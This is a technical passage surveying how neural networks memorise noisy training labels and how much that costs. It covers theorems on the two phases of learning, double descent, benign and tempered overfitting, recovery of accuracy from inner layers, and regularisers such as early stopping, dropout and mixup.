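By step 4, the two pushes on the shared weight w nearly cancel, so it has almost stopped moving. Each correctly labelled image has an error of 0.3, while each mislabelled one has an error of 0.65. Nothing opposes the changes to the private weights, and those of the mislabelled images move more than twice as fast as the others. After about 31 steps, they have become negative enough to outweigh the shared feature, and the model starts to predict the wrong label, B, for the three mislabelled images, which it had classified correctly after a single step.

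The delay depends on the ratio of the shared pull to the private pull, which here is 10 × 1² to 0.5², or 40 to 1. More images per class or weaker private features raise this ratio, so the network learns the pattern faster relative to the exceptions.

Liu, Abedsoltan and Belkin observed the same shift in deep networks. At first, the combined gradient of the correctly labelled examples outweighed that of the mislabelled ones, but this advantage shrank as training went on. The mislabelled examples began to contribute noticeably to the updates around the epoch of best test accuracy.

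In the example, a new image of class A has none of the ten private features, so at step 31 the model still gives class A a probability of about 71%. Memorisation can lower accuracy on new images only if they share details that the network has used to store wrong labels.

### The same two phases in a linear model

Liu and colleagues proved that even a linear classifier behaves this way. In their setup, each example is a list of d numbers. Examples of one class scatter around a point v and those of the other around −v, where v has length 1 and the scatter has standard deviation σ in every direction. Each label has a probability Δ of being redrawn at random from the two classes. The new label can equal the true one, so on average a share Δ/2 of the labels is wrong. They train the classifier on all n examples by gradient descent with cross-entropy loss.

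The scatter is small in any one direction, but over d directions it adds up to a length of about σ√d. When d is large, this is much longer than the distance between the centres, which is 2. Each example therefore consists of a small shared part along v and a large private part, and the private parts of different examples are almost at right angles.

Theorem 1 applies as n and d grow without limit. It requires σ to be below some constant that depends on Δ, and d/n to lie between 1 − Δ/2 and 1. Then, with probability approaching 1, there is a step T, at least of the order of one over the step size, with these properties:

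1. Up to step T, every update points substantially along v, with a cosine of at least 1/6. (For a random direction in a high-dimensional space, it would be close to 0.) By step T, the share of mislabelled examples that the classifier assigns to their true class has risen from about 50% to more than 99.99%.
2. Between the start and step T, the typical size of p − y shrinks for the correctly labelled examples and grows for the mislabelled ones.
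3. If training continues for ever, the classifier ends up fitting every wrong label.

The first part follows from the averaging argument. At the start, p − y has about the same size for all examples, so the update points along the average of the examples, each multiplied by +1 or −1 according to its label. The part private to each example largely cancels in this average. The shared part remains but is multiplied by 1 − Δ, because the redrawn labels contribute nothing on average. With Δ = 0.4, the update's component along v is 60% of what it would be with correct labels.

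The third part holds because, when there are nearly as many dimensions as examples, a flat boundary can separate the examples under almost any labelling. Gradient descent on this loss is known to find such a boundary when one exists. With Δ = 0.4 and 10,000 examples, the theorem requires between 8,000 and 10,000 dimensions. The lower limit rises as the share of wrong labels falls. Fewer wrong labels should be easier to fit, so the limit probably reflects the method of proof and not a real threshold.

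The theorem is weaker than the experiments in two ways. It proves full memorisation only in the limit of endless training, so it doesn't predict a timetable like the one measured on MNIST. It also proves that the influence of the mislabelled examples grows up to step T, but not that it dominates by then. The theorem is still useful because it derives both phases from the same simple ingredients as the ten-image example, a shared direction and many private ones.

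### Why fitting a wrong label means moving far

In *Gradient Descent with Early Stopping is Provably Robust to Label Noise*, Li, Soltanolkotabi and Oymak (2019) proved a related result for a neural network with one hidden layer and linked the order of learning to how far the parameters move.

They assume that the inputs have length 1 and form K tight clusters. Every input lies within a distance ε₀ of its cluster's centre, and all the inputs in a cluster belong to the same class. The labels are numbers between −1 and 1, with a gap of at least δ between classes. In each cluster, at most a share ρ of the labels has been changed to that of another class. The network minimises the squared error, and only its first layer is trained. The theorem needs three further conditions:

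- The hidden layer is wide enough, with a width that depends on the number and arrangement of the clusters but not on the number of examples.
- The clusters are tight enough, with ε₀ at most of the order of δ/K² when the centres are well spread out.
- The share of wrong labels satisfies ρ ≤ δ/8.

The network comes to predict the true class for every input within ε₀ of a cluster centre, including every mislabelled training example. This takes at most on the order of K steps when the centres are well spread out. If the clusters are tight, the parameters have by then moved a distance of at most on the order of √K.

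The third condition is strict, especially when there are many classes. With two classes labelled −1 and 1, the gap is 2, so the theorem allows up to 25% wrong labels. With ten classes in the same interval, the gap is at most 2/9, so the theorem allows at most 2.8%. In an experiment in the same paper, a four-layer network tolerated far more. It was trained on MNIST with 50% random labels and stopped early, and it still predicted the true class for close to 100% of its training images.

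The proof rests on a matrix called the Jacobian, which records how much each parameter affects the output for each training example. It splits the network's errors into independent patterns across the training set, each with a singular value s that measures how strongly the parameters can act on that pattern. Under squared error, and for as long as the Jacobian stays roughly constant, each gradient step multiplies the error in a pattern by

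1 − (step size) × s²

An error shared by a whole cluster belongs to a pattern with a large s, because one change to the parameters corrects it for all the examples. An error on a single example whose neighbours have a different label belongs to a pattern with a small s. Suppose the step size times s² is 0.5 for the first pattern and 0.005 for the second. After ten steps, 0.1% of the first error and 95% of the second remain. The second error takes about 1,000 steps to fall below 1% of its original size.

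Real networks seem to have this structure. Li, Soltanolkotabi and Oymak computed the singular values for a network with 270,000 parameters on the 10,000 CIFAR-10 training images of airplanes and automobiles. Only 10 to 20 singular values exceeded a tenth of the largest. Since the speed depends on s², the network corrects the remaining patterns at most a hundredth as fast as the leading one. The distribution of singular values looked similar before and after training.

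A second theorem, by Li, Soltanolkotabi and Oymak, gives a minimum distance that the parameters must move to fit wrong labels. Suppose two inputs are at most ε₀ apart but their labels differ by at least δ, as happens when one of two near-identical pictures is mislabelled. A randomly initialised network gives similar outputs for such close inputs, so its parameters have to move by at least the order of δ/ε₀ to fit both labels. One wrong label is enough to require this, and halving the distance between the inputs doubles the required movement. This is the theoretical case for early stopping, which ends training before the parameters have moved that far. In an experiment on 3,000 MNIST images, Li, Soltanolkotabi and Oymak also found that a network ended up further from its initial parameters when more of the labels were random.

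Liu, Abedsoltan and Belkin object that the clustering assumption requires several correctly labelled examples in almost the same place as each mislabelled one, which real datasets often lack. The analysis also keeps the parameters close to their initial values, whereas networks used in practice learn new features as they train.

*On the Role of Label Noise in the Feature Learning Process* (2025) removes the second restriction. Each image has two patches. One contains a signal that depends on the true class, and the other contains random noise unique to that image. A two-layer convolutional network trains on two classes, and each label is flipped with a fixed probability below one half. At the end of the first stage of training, the network predicts the true class for every training image, including the mislabelled ones. In the second stage, the loss approaches zero, and the network fits a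 constant share of the wrong labels using the noise patches.

This proof also has demanding conditions. The combined strength of the signal over all n images must be comparable to the strength of a single image's noise. The ratio between these two strengths also set the delay in the ten-image example. Each patch must contain far more than n² values. For 50,000 images, n² is 2.5 billion, while a CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values. The theorem guarantees that test error ends up at no less than half the smaller flip probability, but only for test images that contain noise patches copied from the training set, so it assumes the overlap that the ten-image example lacked.

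None of these theorems fits a real dataset, but in all of them wrong labels use directions that the correct labels hardly use. Bathula and Joshi (2026), in *Fisher Rank Inflation*, checked this on realistic networks. They computed the last layer's gradient for each training example and measured the effective rank of these gradients, which is k if they spread evenly over k directions.

On CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, with every replacement label wrong, the effective rank rose as the networks memorised wrong labels and fell once they had fitted them. Across runs at different noise rates, it peaked at 28.9 with clean labels and 97.1 with 60% noise. Bathula and Joshi also ranked the examples by how much each one added to the peak. Between 69% and 96% of the top hundred were mislabelled, depending on the dataset and network. The figure was 94% on CIFAR-10N, which has labels from human annotators, so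 the pattern also occurs outside artificial noise. The measurements cover only the last layer, and they show that the gradients of mislabelled examples spread out, but not that this spread causes the delay in learning wrong labels.

### A task where wrong labels come first

This explanation depends on same-class examples looking alike to an untrained network. In *Unveiling Memorization–Generalization Coexistence*, Liu and Lu (2026) studied a task where such examples don't look alike, and found that the network learned the wrong labels first and the true ones later.

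In one experiment, researchers trained two-layer networks to add two whole numbers between 0 and 112 and give the remainder after division by 113. The task has 113 classes and 12,769 possible pairs of numbers, half of which they used for training. They replaced a share of the training answers with random wrong ones. Early in training, the networks fitted the wrong answers somewhat faster than the correct ones. This happened with several optimisers and with both small and large networks, and the gap was wider when a smaller share of the answers was wrong.

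Liu and Lu attribute the reversal mainly to full-batch training. Every update uses all the examples, so the directions that help to fit particular wrong labels recur at every step. With small batches, each update contains different wrong labels, so Liu and Lu expect the effect to weaken or disappear. They also found that the gradients of the correct and wrong labels partly opposed each other at the start, but the loss fell for both groups, and faster per example for the wrong labels. They attribute the faster fall to there being fewer wrong labels. That can't be the only reason, because dividing by a smaller number of examples also magnifies the conflict between the two gradients, which slows the fall for the wrong labels.

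Full-batch training cannot be the whole explanation either. The theorems of Liu and colleagues, of Li, Soltanolkotabi and Oymak, and of *On the Role of Label Noise in the Feature Learning Process* all assume full-batch training, and in them the network still learns the true classes first.

Liu and Lu also report the reversal on MNIST, where it would be more troubling because the images are ordinary, but their figures show no sign of early memorisation. They trained with 5% noise and full batches, so each epoch was a single update. After the first, the network matched 10.87% of the wrong labels and only 2.86% of the correct ones. Chance would produce about the same match with the wrong labels. If a network gives the true digit for 2.86% of images and its errors are unrelated to the wrong labels, it will match a random wrong label in (1 − 0.0286)/9 = 10.8% of cases. After the second update,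 the network matched 46% of the correct labels and 6.5% of the wrong ones, where chance would give 6.0%.

The structure of the arithmetic task is a more likely cause. The network receives each number as a separate on-off input, so 3 + 5 and 1 + 7 have the same answer but no input in common. Two sums that share exactly one number, such as 3 + 5 and 3 + 6, always have different answers. Similar inputs in this task therefore never have the same correct label, whereas similar images usually do.

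This could favour the wrong answers, because a mislabelled sum tends to share its label with more of its neighbours than a correctly labelled one does. A sum's neighbours are the other training sums that share one of its numbers, and there are 112 of them on average. If the sum's label is correct, a neighbour can have the same label only by being mislabelled, so at noise rate η about η neighbours share the label on average. If the sum's label is wrong, that label is the correct answer to two sums in the full table that share one of its numbers, and about one of those two is in the training set. Including mislabelled neighbours, about one neighbour shares a wrong label, whatever the noise rate. At 30% noise, the average is therefore about 1 neighbour for a wrong label and 0.3 for a correct one.

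An early update that spreads from one sum to its neighbours would therefore help the wrong labels more. The difference, 1 − η, grows as the noise rate falls, which matches the wider gap Liu and Lu observed at lower noise rates. This match is suggestive but does not test the explanation. Training on the same sums with small batches would show how much of the effect is due to batch size.

The networks soon reached 100% accuracy on the training labels, including the wrong ones, but their accuracy on unseen sums rose only much later. Even with 80% noise, the parameters of sufficiently wide networks contained the rule for addition, though memorised answers obscured it. Liu and Lu recovered almost perfect addition from these networks by keeping only the strongest frequency in each hidden unit's weights.

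On a task like this, stopping early would produce a network that had not yet learned the rule, and its early predictions would make poor training targets. Both remedies need a phase in which the network predicts the true class for examples with wrong labels. Networks trained on images go through such a phase because pictures of the same class already look alike. When the labels follow a rule that can't be inferred from how similar the inputs are, the network may never go through that phase.

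## How much memorised wrong labels cost on new images

To memorise a wrong label, a network only has to change its prediction for one training image. The damage depends on how many new images also get the changed prediction. Networks trained until they fit every label usually misclassify many new images, often at a rate close to the share of wrong labels. This error rate tends to peak when the network is just large enough to fit the training set. Even then, the network's inner layers often contain enough information to classify new images much better than the network does.

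### One neighbour or five

Nearest-neighbour prediction classifies a new image by looking up the most similar training images. Suppose there are two classes, 30% of the training labels are wrong, the errors are independent, and a new image's neighbours all belong to its true class.

A rule that copies the label of the single nearest neighbour is wrong 30% of the time, because each mislabelled image decides the prediction for the whole region around it. A majority vote of the five nearest neighbours fails only if at least three of the five labels are wrong:

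10 × 0.3³ × 0.7² + 5 × 0.3⁴ × 0.7 + 0.3⁵ = 0.163

The error is therefore 16.3%. With 25 neighbours it is below 2%.

The copying rule also fits every training label, since each training image is its own nearest neighbour. The vote of five reproduces a wrong label only if at least two of the other four neighbours are mislabelled too, which happens 35% of the time. The copying rule's extra errors on new images come from applying memorised labels to the images around them, not from fitting the wrong labels. A rule that gives each training image its stored label and uses the vote for all other images also fits every wrong label, but its error on new images is only 16.3%.

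The copying rule's error stays at 30% even with more data. Mallinar, Simon and colleagues (2022) note in *Benign, Tempered, or Catastrophic* that the error falls towards the lowest possible level if the number of neighbours grows with the logarithm of the number of training images.

### Many networks do little better than copying

The copying rule gives a useful yardstick for real networks. Take a network that reaches accuracy a when trained on correct labels, and replace its answers with wrong ones as often as the training labels are wrong. If a share w of the labels is wrong and there are C classes, the expected accuracy has the same form as the earlier formula for noisy validation labels:

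(1 − w)a + w(1 − a)/(C − 1)

In *Decoding Generalization from Memorization in Deep Neural Networks*, Ketha and Ramaswamy (2025) trained several networks without dropout or early stopping until they fitted nearly all their labels. They used symmetric noise in which the new label could equal the true one, so noise rates of 20%, 40%, 60% and 80% made 18%, 36%, 54% and 72% of the labels wrong. The table compares the test accuracies (in per cent) of two of these networks with the yardstick.

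| Wrong labels | Perceptron, MNIST | Copying | ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | Copying |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 97.9 | 97.9 | 80.0 | 80.0 |
| 18% | 87.4 | 80.3 | 67.4 | 66.0 |
| 36% | 73.3 | 62.7 | 51.5 | 52.0 |
| 54% | 54.2 | 45.1 | 34.5 | 38.0 |
| 72% | 32.1 | 27.6 | 20.0 | 24.0 |

ResNet-18's accuracy stays within four points of the copying yardstick at every noise level. It falls below the yardstick at high noise, probably because it has fewer correct labels to learn from, which the yardstick does not account for. The perceptron beats the yardstick by 5 to 11 points, so some of the wrong labels it memorised do not affect its predictions on new images.

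When there are many correct labels, networks can be far more accurate than the labels they were trained on. In *Deep Learning is Robust to Massive Label Noise* (2017), Rolnick, Veit and colleagues reported more than 90% test accuracy on MNIST after adding 100 randomly labelled examples for every correctly labelled one. A network that reproduced the training labels' error rate on new images would score about 11%.

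That experiment added random labels and kept all the correct ones. Each digit had about 6,000 correct labels and 600,000 random ones spread over ten classes, so the true class got about 66,000 labels and each wrong class about 60,000. Chance moves these counts by only a few hundred, so the true class has a clear lead. Replacing 99% of the original labels instead would leave the true class only about 60 labels ahead for each digit, and chance would move each count by more than 20. How much noise a network can tolerate therefore depends on more than the noise rate.

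### The worst size is the one that barely fits

The damage also depends on the size of the network. In *Deep Double Descent*, Nakkiran, Kaplun and colleagues (2019) trained ResNet18 networks of many widths on CIFAR-10 for 4,000 epochs, with up to 20% symmetric label noise in which every changed label was wrong. As the networks got wider, test error fell, rose to a peak, then fell again. The peak came near the interpolation threshold, where a network is just large enough to fit all its training labels.

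With the original CIFAR-10 labels, test error levelled off around the threshold. Label noise turned this plateau into a peak, and more noise moved the peak towards wider networks, because a network needs more capacity to fit more wrong labels. *Unraveling the Enigma of Double Descent* (2023) reports the same changes for ResNet18 at noise rates of 0%, 10% and 20%. However, Nakkiran and colleagues found a peak on CIFAR-100 even without label noise.

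A straight line through two points shows why a model that can only just fit its training data does so badly on new data. Suppose the true value is 0 everywhere, but we measure 0 at x = 0 and, wrongly, 1 at x = 0.1. The only line through both points is y = 10x, which predicts 10 at x = 1. A more flexible curve could rise to 1 near x = 0.1 and return to 0. Windows on Theory's *Deep Double Descent (cross-posted on OpenAI blog)* (2019) gives a similar example, in which a polynomial of degree 1,000 fitted by gradient descent passes through every noisy point and still follows the true curve closely.

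Nakkiran and colleagues suspect that the same thing happens in deep networks. At the threshold, effectively only one solution fits the data, and making it fit wrong labels disrupts its predictions everywhere. Larger networks have many solutions that fit, and gradient descent can find one that stores the wrong labels with less damage. In support of this, the researchers found that combining several networks' predictions helped a great deal near the threshold, as expected if each network's errors depend heavily on chance.

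*Phenomenology of Double Descent in Finite-Width Neural Networks* (2022) derives a related result from the curvature of the loss. Near the threshold, the smallest non-zero curvature approaches zero, so the parameters can move a long way in the corresponding direction to fit a small error in the labels. This adds a term to the test error that grows in proportion to the noise. Suitable regularisation can shrink or remove the peak in test error because it stops this term from becoming very large. Self-adaptive training, which uses running averages of a network's past predictions as targets, also removes the peak.

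It is less clear how large networks limit the damage. *Deep Double Descent via Smooth Interpolation* (2022) found that they predicted the given label, right or wrong, throughout a large volume around each training image, so they did not confine wrong labels to narrow regions. Networks near the threshold fitted their training points sharply, especially the mislabelled ones. The large volumes may matter little, because they contain altered versions of training images and a new photograph may rarely fall inside one.

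Training time has a similar effect to size. Nakkiran and colleagues define effective model complexity as the largest number of examples that a training procedure can fit almost perfectly. Longer training raises this number, so a large network can pass through the threshold during a single run. With 20% label noise, the test error of large networks fell, rose and fell again during training. The error of medium-sized networks fell and then rose, so they did best when stopped early, while the error of small networks kept falling.

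In some runs with 10% noise, the final error was below the first minimum, so early stopping isn't always best. But the second fall isn't a reliable fix. The small MNIST networks described earlier showed no second fall in 200 epochs, although Nakkiran and colleagues trained for up to 4,000.

More data can also fail to help. A larger training set needs a larger network to fit it, so adding images can push a network that easily fitted the smaller set back to the threshold. Some convolutional networks trained to completion on CIFAR-10 did no better with four times as many training images.

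### When fitting the noise does no harm

Mallinar and colleagues classify training methods by what happens to their error as the training set grows without limit:

- Overfitting is benign if the error approaches the lowest possible level, even though the model fits the noise.
- It is tempered if the error settles above that level but below chance.
- It is catastrophic if the error approaches that of random guessing.

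*Benign Overfitting in Linear Regression* (Bartlett, Long and colleagues, 2020) gave conditions for the benign case. Roughly, the inputs must vary strongly in a few directions that carry the true pattern, and weakly in many others. These weak directions must far outnumber the training examples and be similar to each other in strength. The model can then fit the noise using the weak directions, which hardly affect its predictions for new inputs.

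A rough calculation shows why the number of directions matters. Suppose the labels are +1 and −1, and a linear model has learned the pattern, so its output is close to +1 or −1. Fitting a wrong label means changing the output for that example by 2. The model does this using the example's private part, which points in a random direction among D equally strong ones. A new example's private part points in a different random direction, so it picks up only about 1/√D of the change. The effects of m wrong labels have random signs and together come to about

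2√(m/D)

With 1,000 wrong labels and 100,000 directions, this is 0.2, which is too small to reverse many predictions. With 10,000 directions, it is about 0.63, which is enough to reverse roughly 6%. If D stays fixed while the training set grows, m grows too and the protection disappears.

Much of the theory of benign overfitting assumes more dimensions than examples. Mallinar and colleagues object that real tasks have a fixed dimension, while developers can keep collecting data. CIFAR-10 already has far more training images than numbers per image.

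They tested this with a Wide ResNet (a ResNet with more filters per layer) that separated the animals in CIFAR-10 from the vehicles. They flipped some of the training labels and trained the network until it fitted every label. Test error rose with the share of flipped labels and levelled off above zero as the training set grew, so overfitting was tempered. Overfitting was also tempered when a perceptron was trained to fit every label on a two-class version of MNIST, but it was benign when the same network was trained for one epoch, which was too short for it to memorise the wrong labels.

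They also derived results for kernel regression, which predicts from a new input's similarity to each training input. If the kernel's eigenvalues, which measure how easily it fits each successive pattern, fall as 1/iᵅ with α above 1, then in the limit the noise adds α − 1 times its own variance to the squared error. At α = 1.2, it adds 20% of its variance. The Laplace kernel, whose similarity function has a sharp peak, is tempered. The smooth Gaussian kernel is catastrophic, presumably because fitting one wrong label causes large swings in its predictions elsewhere.

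Gradient descent may not be essential for limiting the damage. Madhow and Wang (2026), in *Deep lifts*, studied a network whose parameters are drawn at random from all those that fit the training data, including the corrupted labels. Suppose a small network can represent the true pattern, and a share ε of the labels is corrupted. For a network of width W, they proved that with enough data and depth, the error is at most of the order of

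W × ε

up to logarithmic factors. The proof adds narrow spikes to the small network, one for each corrupted label, to show that a fairly small network can both fit the noise and predict well elsewhere. Many settings of the larger network's parameters behave in almost the same way, so a random draw is likely to generalise.

The bound is far too loose for ordinary networks. With 10% corruption, it reaches 100% error at width 10, even ignoring the logarithmic factors and constants. It gives an upper limit on the damage, so it doesn't show that some damage must remain.

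*On the Role of Label Noise in the Feature Learning Process* proves lasting harm under the assumption that test images contain exact copies of the details the network used to memorise wrong labels. The linear calculation assumes the opposite extreme. Real images evidently lie somewhere in between, and the experiments with trained networks mostly show tempered overfitting.

### Good features under random labels

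A network can predict badly on new images and still have useful features. This happened with ResNet18 after training on random CIFAR-10 labels with data augmentation. Its features were better for classifying images than those of an untrained network, which Anagnostidis and colleagues call benign memorisation.

The result also held on harder datasets. On CIFAR-100, features learned from random labels with augmentation gave 42.7% accuracy in the same nearest-neighbour test, compared with 16.6% for an untrained network and 68.2% for one trained on true labels. On TinyImageNet, the figures were 33.4%, 4.6% and 46.6%. All these tests used true labels to classify the features, so they measure how well the features could classify images if correct labels were available.

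Anagnostidis and colleagues measured how well a network recognises altered versions of one picture by dividing the average distance between the features of two versions by the average distance between those of different pictures. A lower ratio means that the network is less sensitive to the alterations. The ratio was 0.87 for an untrained network. After training on random labels, it was 0.99 without augmentation and 0.68 with augmentation, close to the 0.69 for training on true labels with augmentation.

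Another experiment shows that it isn't enough for the extra images to share a true class. The researchers replaced the altered copies of each of 1,000 training images with 50 different images of the same true class, and gave all 50 the same random label. The nearest-neighbour test then gave 12.4%, compared with 54.7% for ordinary augmentation of 1,000 images. Fifty different cats share much less than fifty crops of one cat, and other groups of cats have other random labels, so learning what cats have in common does little to help the network fit the labels.

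Benign memorisation is also slow. Neither the training loss nor the quality of the features improved for about 3,000 epochs, and then both improved rapidly.

### Recovering accuracy from the inner layers

Ketha and Ramaswamy found that a probe, a simple classifier applied to an inner layer's outputs, can often classify new images better than the memorising network itself, even when the probe is built without any true labels. To build it, they passed the training images through a fully trained network, recorded one layer's outputs, and grouped these by their noisy labels. For each group, they used principal component analysis to find the directions that account for 99% of the variation. The probe assigns a new image to the class whose directions are closest in angle to the layer's output for that image.

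The table gives test accuracies in per cent for the best layer of each network, averaged over three runs. For the last column, the training images were grouped by their true labels, although the network had learned from the noisy ones.

| Network | Wrong labels | Network itself | Probe, noisy labels | Probe, true labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perceptron, MNIST | 18% | 87.4 | 96.9 | 97.0 |
| Perceptron, MNIST | 36% | 73.3 | 96.5 | 96.7 |
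| Perceptron, MNIST | 54% | 54.2 | 94.8 | 96.3 |
| Perceptron, MNIST | 72% | 32.1 | 83.4 | 95.8 |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 18% | 67.4 | 67.1 | 69.4 |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 36% | 51.5 | 62.0 | 68.1 |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 54% | 34.5 | 57.7 | 66.7 |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 72% | 20.0 | 43.9 | 65.8 |

With 54% of the MNIST labels wrong, the probe classified 94.8% of new digits correctly and the network 54.2%. The probe probably did better because it averages over thousands of images per class, much as the vote of five neighbours averages over a few. Under symmetric noise, images with a given label still belong to that class more often than to any other. A much simpler probe, which compares an image with the average output for each class, did about as well overall.

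Two details make the results look better than they are. Ketha and Ramaswamy chose the best layer by its test accuracy, which a developer without clean labels could not do. Some of the recovered accuracy also comes from the images and the probe, not from anything the network learned. With 72% of the MNIST labels wrong, the same probe did better on the layers of an untrained network than on those of the trained one. In most other cases, the trained network's best layer did better.

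The probe can memorise wrong labels itself and still predict better than the network. For AlexNet on CIFAR-100 at a noise rate of 40%, it raised test accuracy from 20.5% to 31.4%, but it recovered the true class for only 0.43% of the mislabelled training images. Relabelling the training set with this probe would therefore correct almost none of the wrong labels. The probe probably memorises them because each class has only about 500 training images and a layer has up to 4,096 outputs, which gives the probe enough directions to fit nearly every training image to its given label.

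In a follow-up, *On the Dynamics & Transferability of Latent Generalization during Memorization*, Ketha and Ramaswamy (2026) tracked the probe during training. In most networks, the probe's accuracy rose with the network's and peaked at about the same time. The network's accuracy then fell steeply, while the probe's accuracy on the best layers usually fell less and then levelled off. In ResNet-18 at high noise rates, however, the probe was more accurate on some early layers before any training than the network was at its best epoch, and training changed the first of these layers very little. Much of the accuracy recovered from ResNet-18 may therefore owe little to early learning.

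Ketha and Ramaswamy also tried to repair the networks. They summarised each class by a single direction in the last hidden layer, again using the noisy labels, and replaced the network's final weights with these directions. In most cases, test accuracy rose without further training. Accuracy on the noisy training labels was generally close to the share of labels that were correct, as expected if the network had stopped reproducing the wrong ones. The repair failed for ResNet-18, whose later layers were no more accurate than the network itself.

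The improvement often faded when training continued on the same labels. Ketha and Ramaswamy replaced the weights at epoch 40 and then trained for another 60 epochs, with one run per setting. Convolutional networks on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST kept most of the gain at low and moderate noise. In many other cases, accuracy fell again because fitting the wrong labels still lowered the loss.

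## Regularisers and loss functions that weaken the pull of wrong labels

A network memorises wrong labels because fitting them lowers the training loss. Developers can stop training before the network memorises them, add a penalty that discourages memorisation, or vary the training images so that individual images are harder to memorise. They can also replace cross-entropy with a loss that is less sensitive to labels to which the network assigns low probability. These methods don't identify or correct wrong labels, but on CIFAR-10 with 40% symmetric noise, the better ones raise accuracy several points above that of standard training stopped early.

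### Stopping before memorisation

Early stopping has some theoretical support, since fitting wrong labels requires the parameters to move further than learning the true classes does. In practice, it is hard to choose the stopping epoch without clean labels. Under symmetric noise, a noisy validation set is good enough, because clean and noisy accuracy rise and fall together.

Asymmetric noise breaks this link, so the model with the best noisy accuracy may not have the best clean accuracy. Suppose annotators have labelled 42% of cats as dogs. On a noisy validation set, a model that recognises a cat is counted as right 58% of the time, one that mistakes it for a dog 42% of the time, and one that mistakes it for a truck never. Mistaking cats for dogs therefore only slightly lowers noisy accuracy.

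*Noisy Early Stopping for Noisy Labels* proves that symmetric noise is the only kind for which choosing a model by its accuracy on noisy labels always gives the right one. With 42% asymmetric noise, choosing a decision tree's depth this way gave an accuracy on clean labels 18% below the best available. For a neural network on the same data, however, accuracy on clean and noisy labels peaked at almost the same epoch.

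The same study compared noisy and clean validation sets on ten noisy datasets with six loss functions, and stopped training after ten epochs without improvement. In 93% of cases, the noisy set did at least as well as the clean one or the difference was within the uncertainty. Their results diverged once a wrong label was more common than the right one in some class.

Early stopping doesn't always help, even with clean validation labels. On CIFAR-10 with asymmetric noise, cross-entropy reached 83.6% accuracy with early stopping, whether the validation labels were clean or noisy, and 84.5% when training ran to the end. Stopping after ten epochs without improvement was probably too soon.

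A validation set also takes images away from training. Yuan, Feng and Liu (2025), in *Early Stopping Against Label Noise Without Validation Data*, propose a rule called Label Wave that needs none:

1. After each epoch, count the training images whose predicted class has changed since the previous epoch.
2. Average this count over the last few epochs.
3. Save the network whenever the average reaches a new low.
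4. Stop when the average has failed to improve a set number of times, and use the saved network.

The count falls at first, as the network learns the pattern and its predictions settle. It rises when the network starts to fit wrong labels, because this disturbs its other predictions. In one experiment, the network stopped giving stable correct predictions for more than half of the correctly labelled training images during this phase. Once the network has memorised most of the labels, its predictions settle and the count falls again. The rule therefore uses the first minimum rather than the lowest point of the whole run.

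On CIFAR-10 with 40% symmetric noise, where the random replacement labels apparently excluded the true one, Label Wave gave 81.6% test accuracy. Holding out images for validation gave 80.3% with 5% held out and 77.4% with 30%. Much of Label Wave's advantage presumably comes from training on more images. A developer could recover some of it by choosing the epoch on held-out images and then retraining on the full set, but the comparison doesn't include this option.

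Label Wave also worked on CIFAR-10 with human labels, about 40% of which were wrong. It reached 76.0% accuracy, against 76.2% at the best epoch. The reported gap was below one point in every setting. Some of the figures must be wrong, however, because in two settings they put Label Wave above the best epoch of the same run, which is impossible.

If a small clean validation set is available, the method in *How does Early Stopping Help Generalization against Label Noise?* (2019) uses it to find the point in training where validation error was lowest. It then returns to the network from that point and continues training it on a subset of examples whose labels are probably correct.

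### Weight decay and dropout

Weight decay adds a penalty to the loss, usually λ/2 times the sum of the squared parameters. In the earlier example of ten class A images, three of them labelled B, the shared weight helps to fit all seven correct labels at once, while fitting each wrong label requires a large private weight. Memorising a wrong label therefore adds more to the penalty than fitting a correct one, which is why weight decay can prevent memorisation.

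Whether the penalty is high enough depends on λ. Setting the gradient of the penalised loss to zero gives the probabilities at which the model settles, however long training continues:

| Penalty strength λ | P(A), labelled A | P(A), labelled B |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 85% | 33% |
| 0.25 | 74% | 55% |

The model still memorises all three wrong labels with the weaker penalty. The stronger penalty leads it to predict the true class for every image, but also lowers its confidence on the correctly labelled ones.

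In experiments with real networks, weight decay did not reliably stop them from fitting random labels. Zhang and colleagues found that with weight decay, Inception and the multilayer perceptrons still fitted random CIFAR-10 labels perfectly, while AlexNet failed to converge. On ImageNet, Inception fitted fewer random labels with weight decay alone (87.8%) than with dropout added (91.2%), although dropout should make fitting harder.

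Dropout sets a random selection of a layer's outputs to zero at each training step. If a network stores a label in a few units, it loses that label whenever dropout removes them, but it can spread a pattern common to thousands of images over many units and relearn it from each image.

Arpit and colleagues tested whether regularisers hinder memorisation more than they hinder ordinary learning. They trained convolutional networks on CIFAR-10, some with the true labels and some with random ones, and varied the strength of each regulariser. They compared how well the networks fitted the random labels with the best validation accuracy on the real data. Dropout was the most effective single regulariser, greatly reducing the fit to random labels while only slightly lowering accuracy on real data. Combining it with adversarial training, which uses images altered slightly to change the network's prediction,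 worked better still.

The two studies conflict less than they seem to. Zhang and colleagues kept the settings they had used for the true labels, while Arpit and colleagues tried many strengths of regularisation. Arpit and colleagues also used a small AlexNet-type network, and Zhang and colleagues found that weight decay did stop this type from fitting random labels. Neither result directly covers the practical case of a dataset that mixes correct and wrong labels, because Arpit and colleagues used true and random labels in separate runs. In a mixed dataset, a regulariser must keep the network from fitting the wrong labels without also keeping it from fitting correct labels on unusual images.

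### Augmentation and mixup

Data augmentation hinders memorisation, but networks trained with it can still fit random labels, and every crop of a mislabelled picture carries the same wrong label. Augmentation also helps when the labels are correct. In Zhang and colleagues' experiments on ImageNet with the original labels, augmentation alone raised test accuracy from 59.8% to 73.0%, and weight decay alone raised it to 67.2%.

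Mixup changes the labels as well as the images. It blends two training examples in proportions m and 1 − m:

image = m × image₁ + (1 − m) × image₂

target = m × label₁ + (1 − m) × label₂

Suppose the classes are cat, chicken and dog, and both pictures show chickens, but the second is labelled dog. With m = 0.7, a pixel with brightness 200 in the first picture and 100 in the second becomes 0.7 × 200 + 0.3 × 100 = 170. The target becomes 0.7 × (0, 1, 0) + 0.3 × (0, 0, 1) = (0, 0.7, 0.3).

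If the network's prediction for the blend is (0.21, 0.69, 0.10), the gradient with respect to the logits is (0.21, −0.01, −0.20). For the mislabelled picture alone, the same prediction would give a gradient of (0.21, 0.69, −0.90). With the blend, the wrong label raises the dog logit by 0.20 instead of 0.90 and no longer pushes the chicken logit down.

Mixup leaves the average accuracy of the labels unchanged. If 36% of the labels are wrong, 36% of the total weight in the blended targets is still wrong, and it is spread over more examples, since 59% of blends contain at least one wrong label. Mixup probably helps because each picture's partner and blending proportion keep changing. To memorise a wrong label, the network has to detect details unique to one picture when they are blended with many other pictures at many different strengths.

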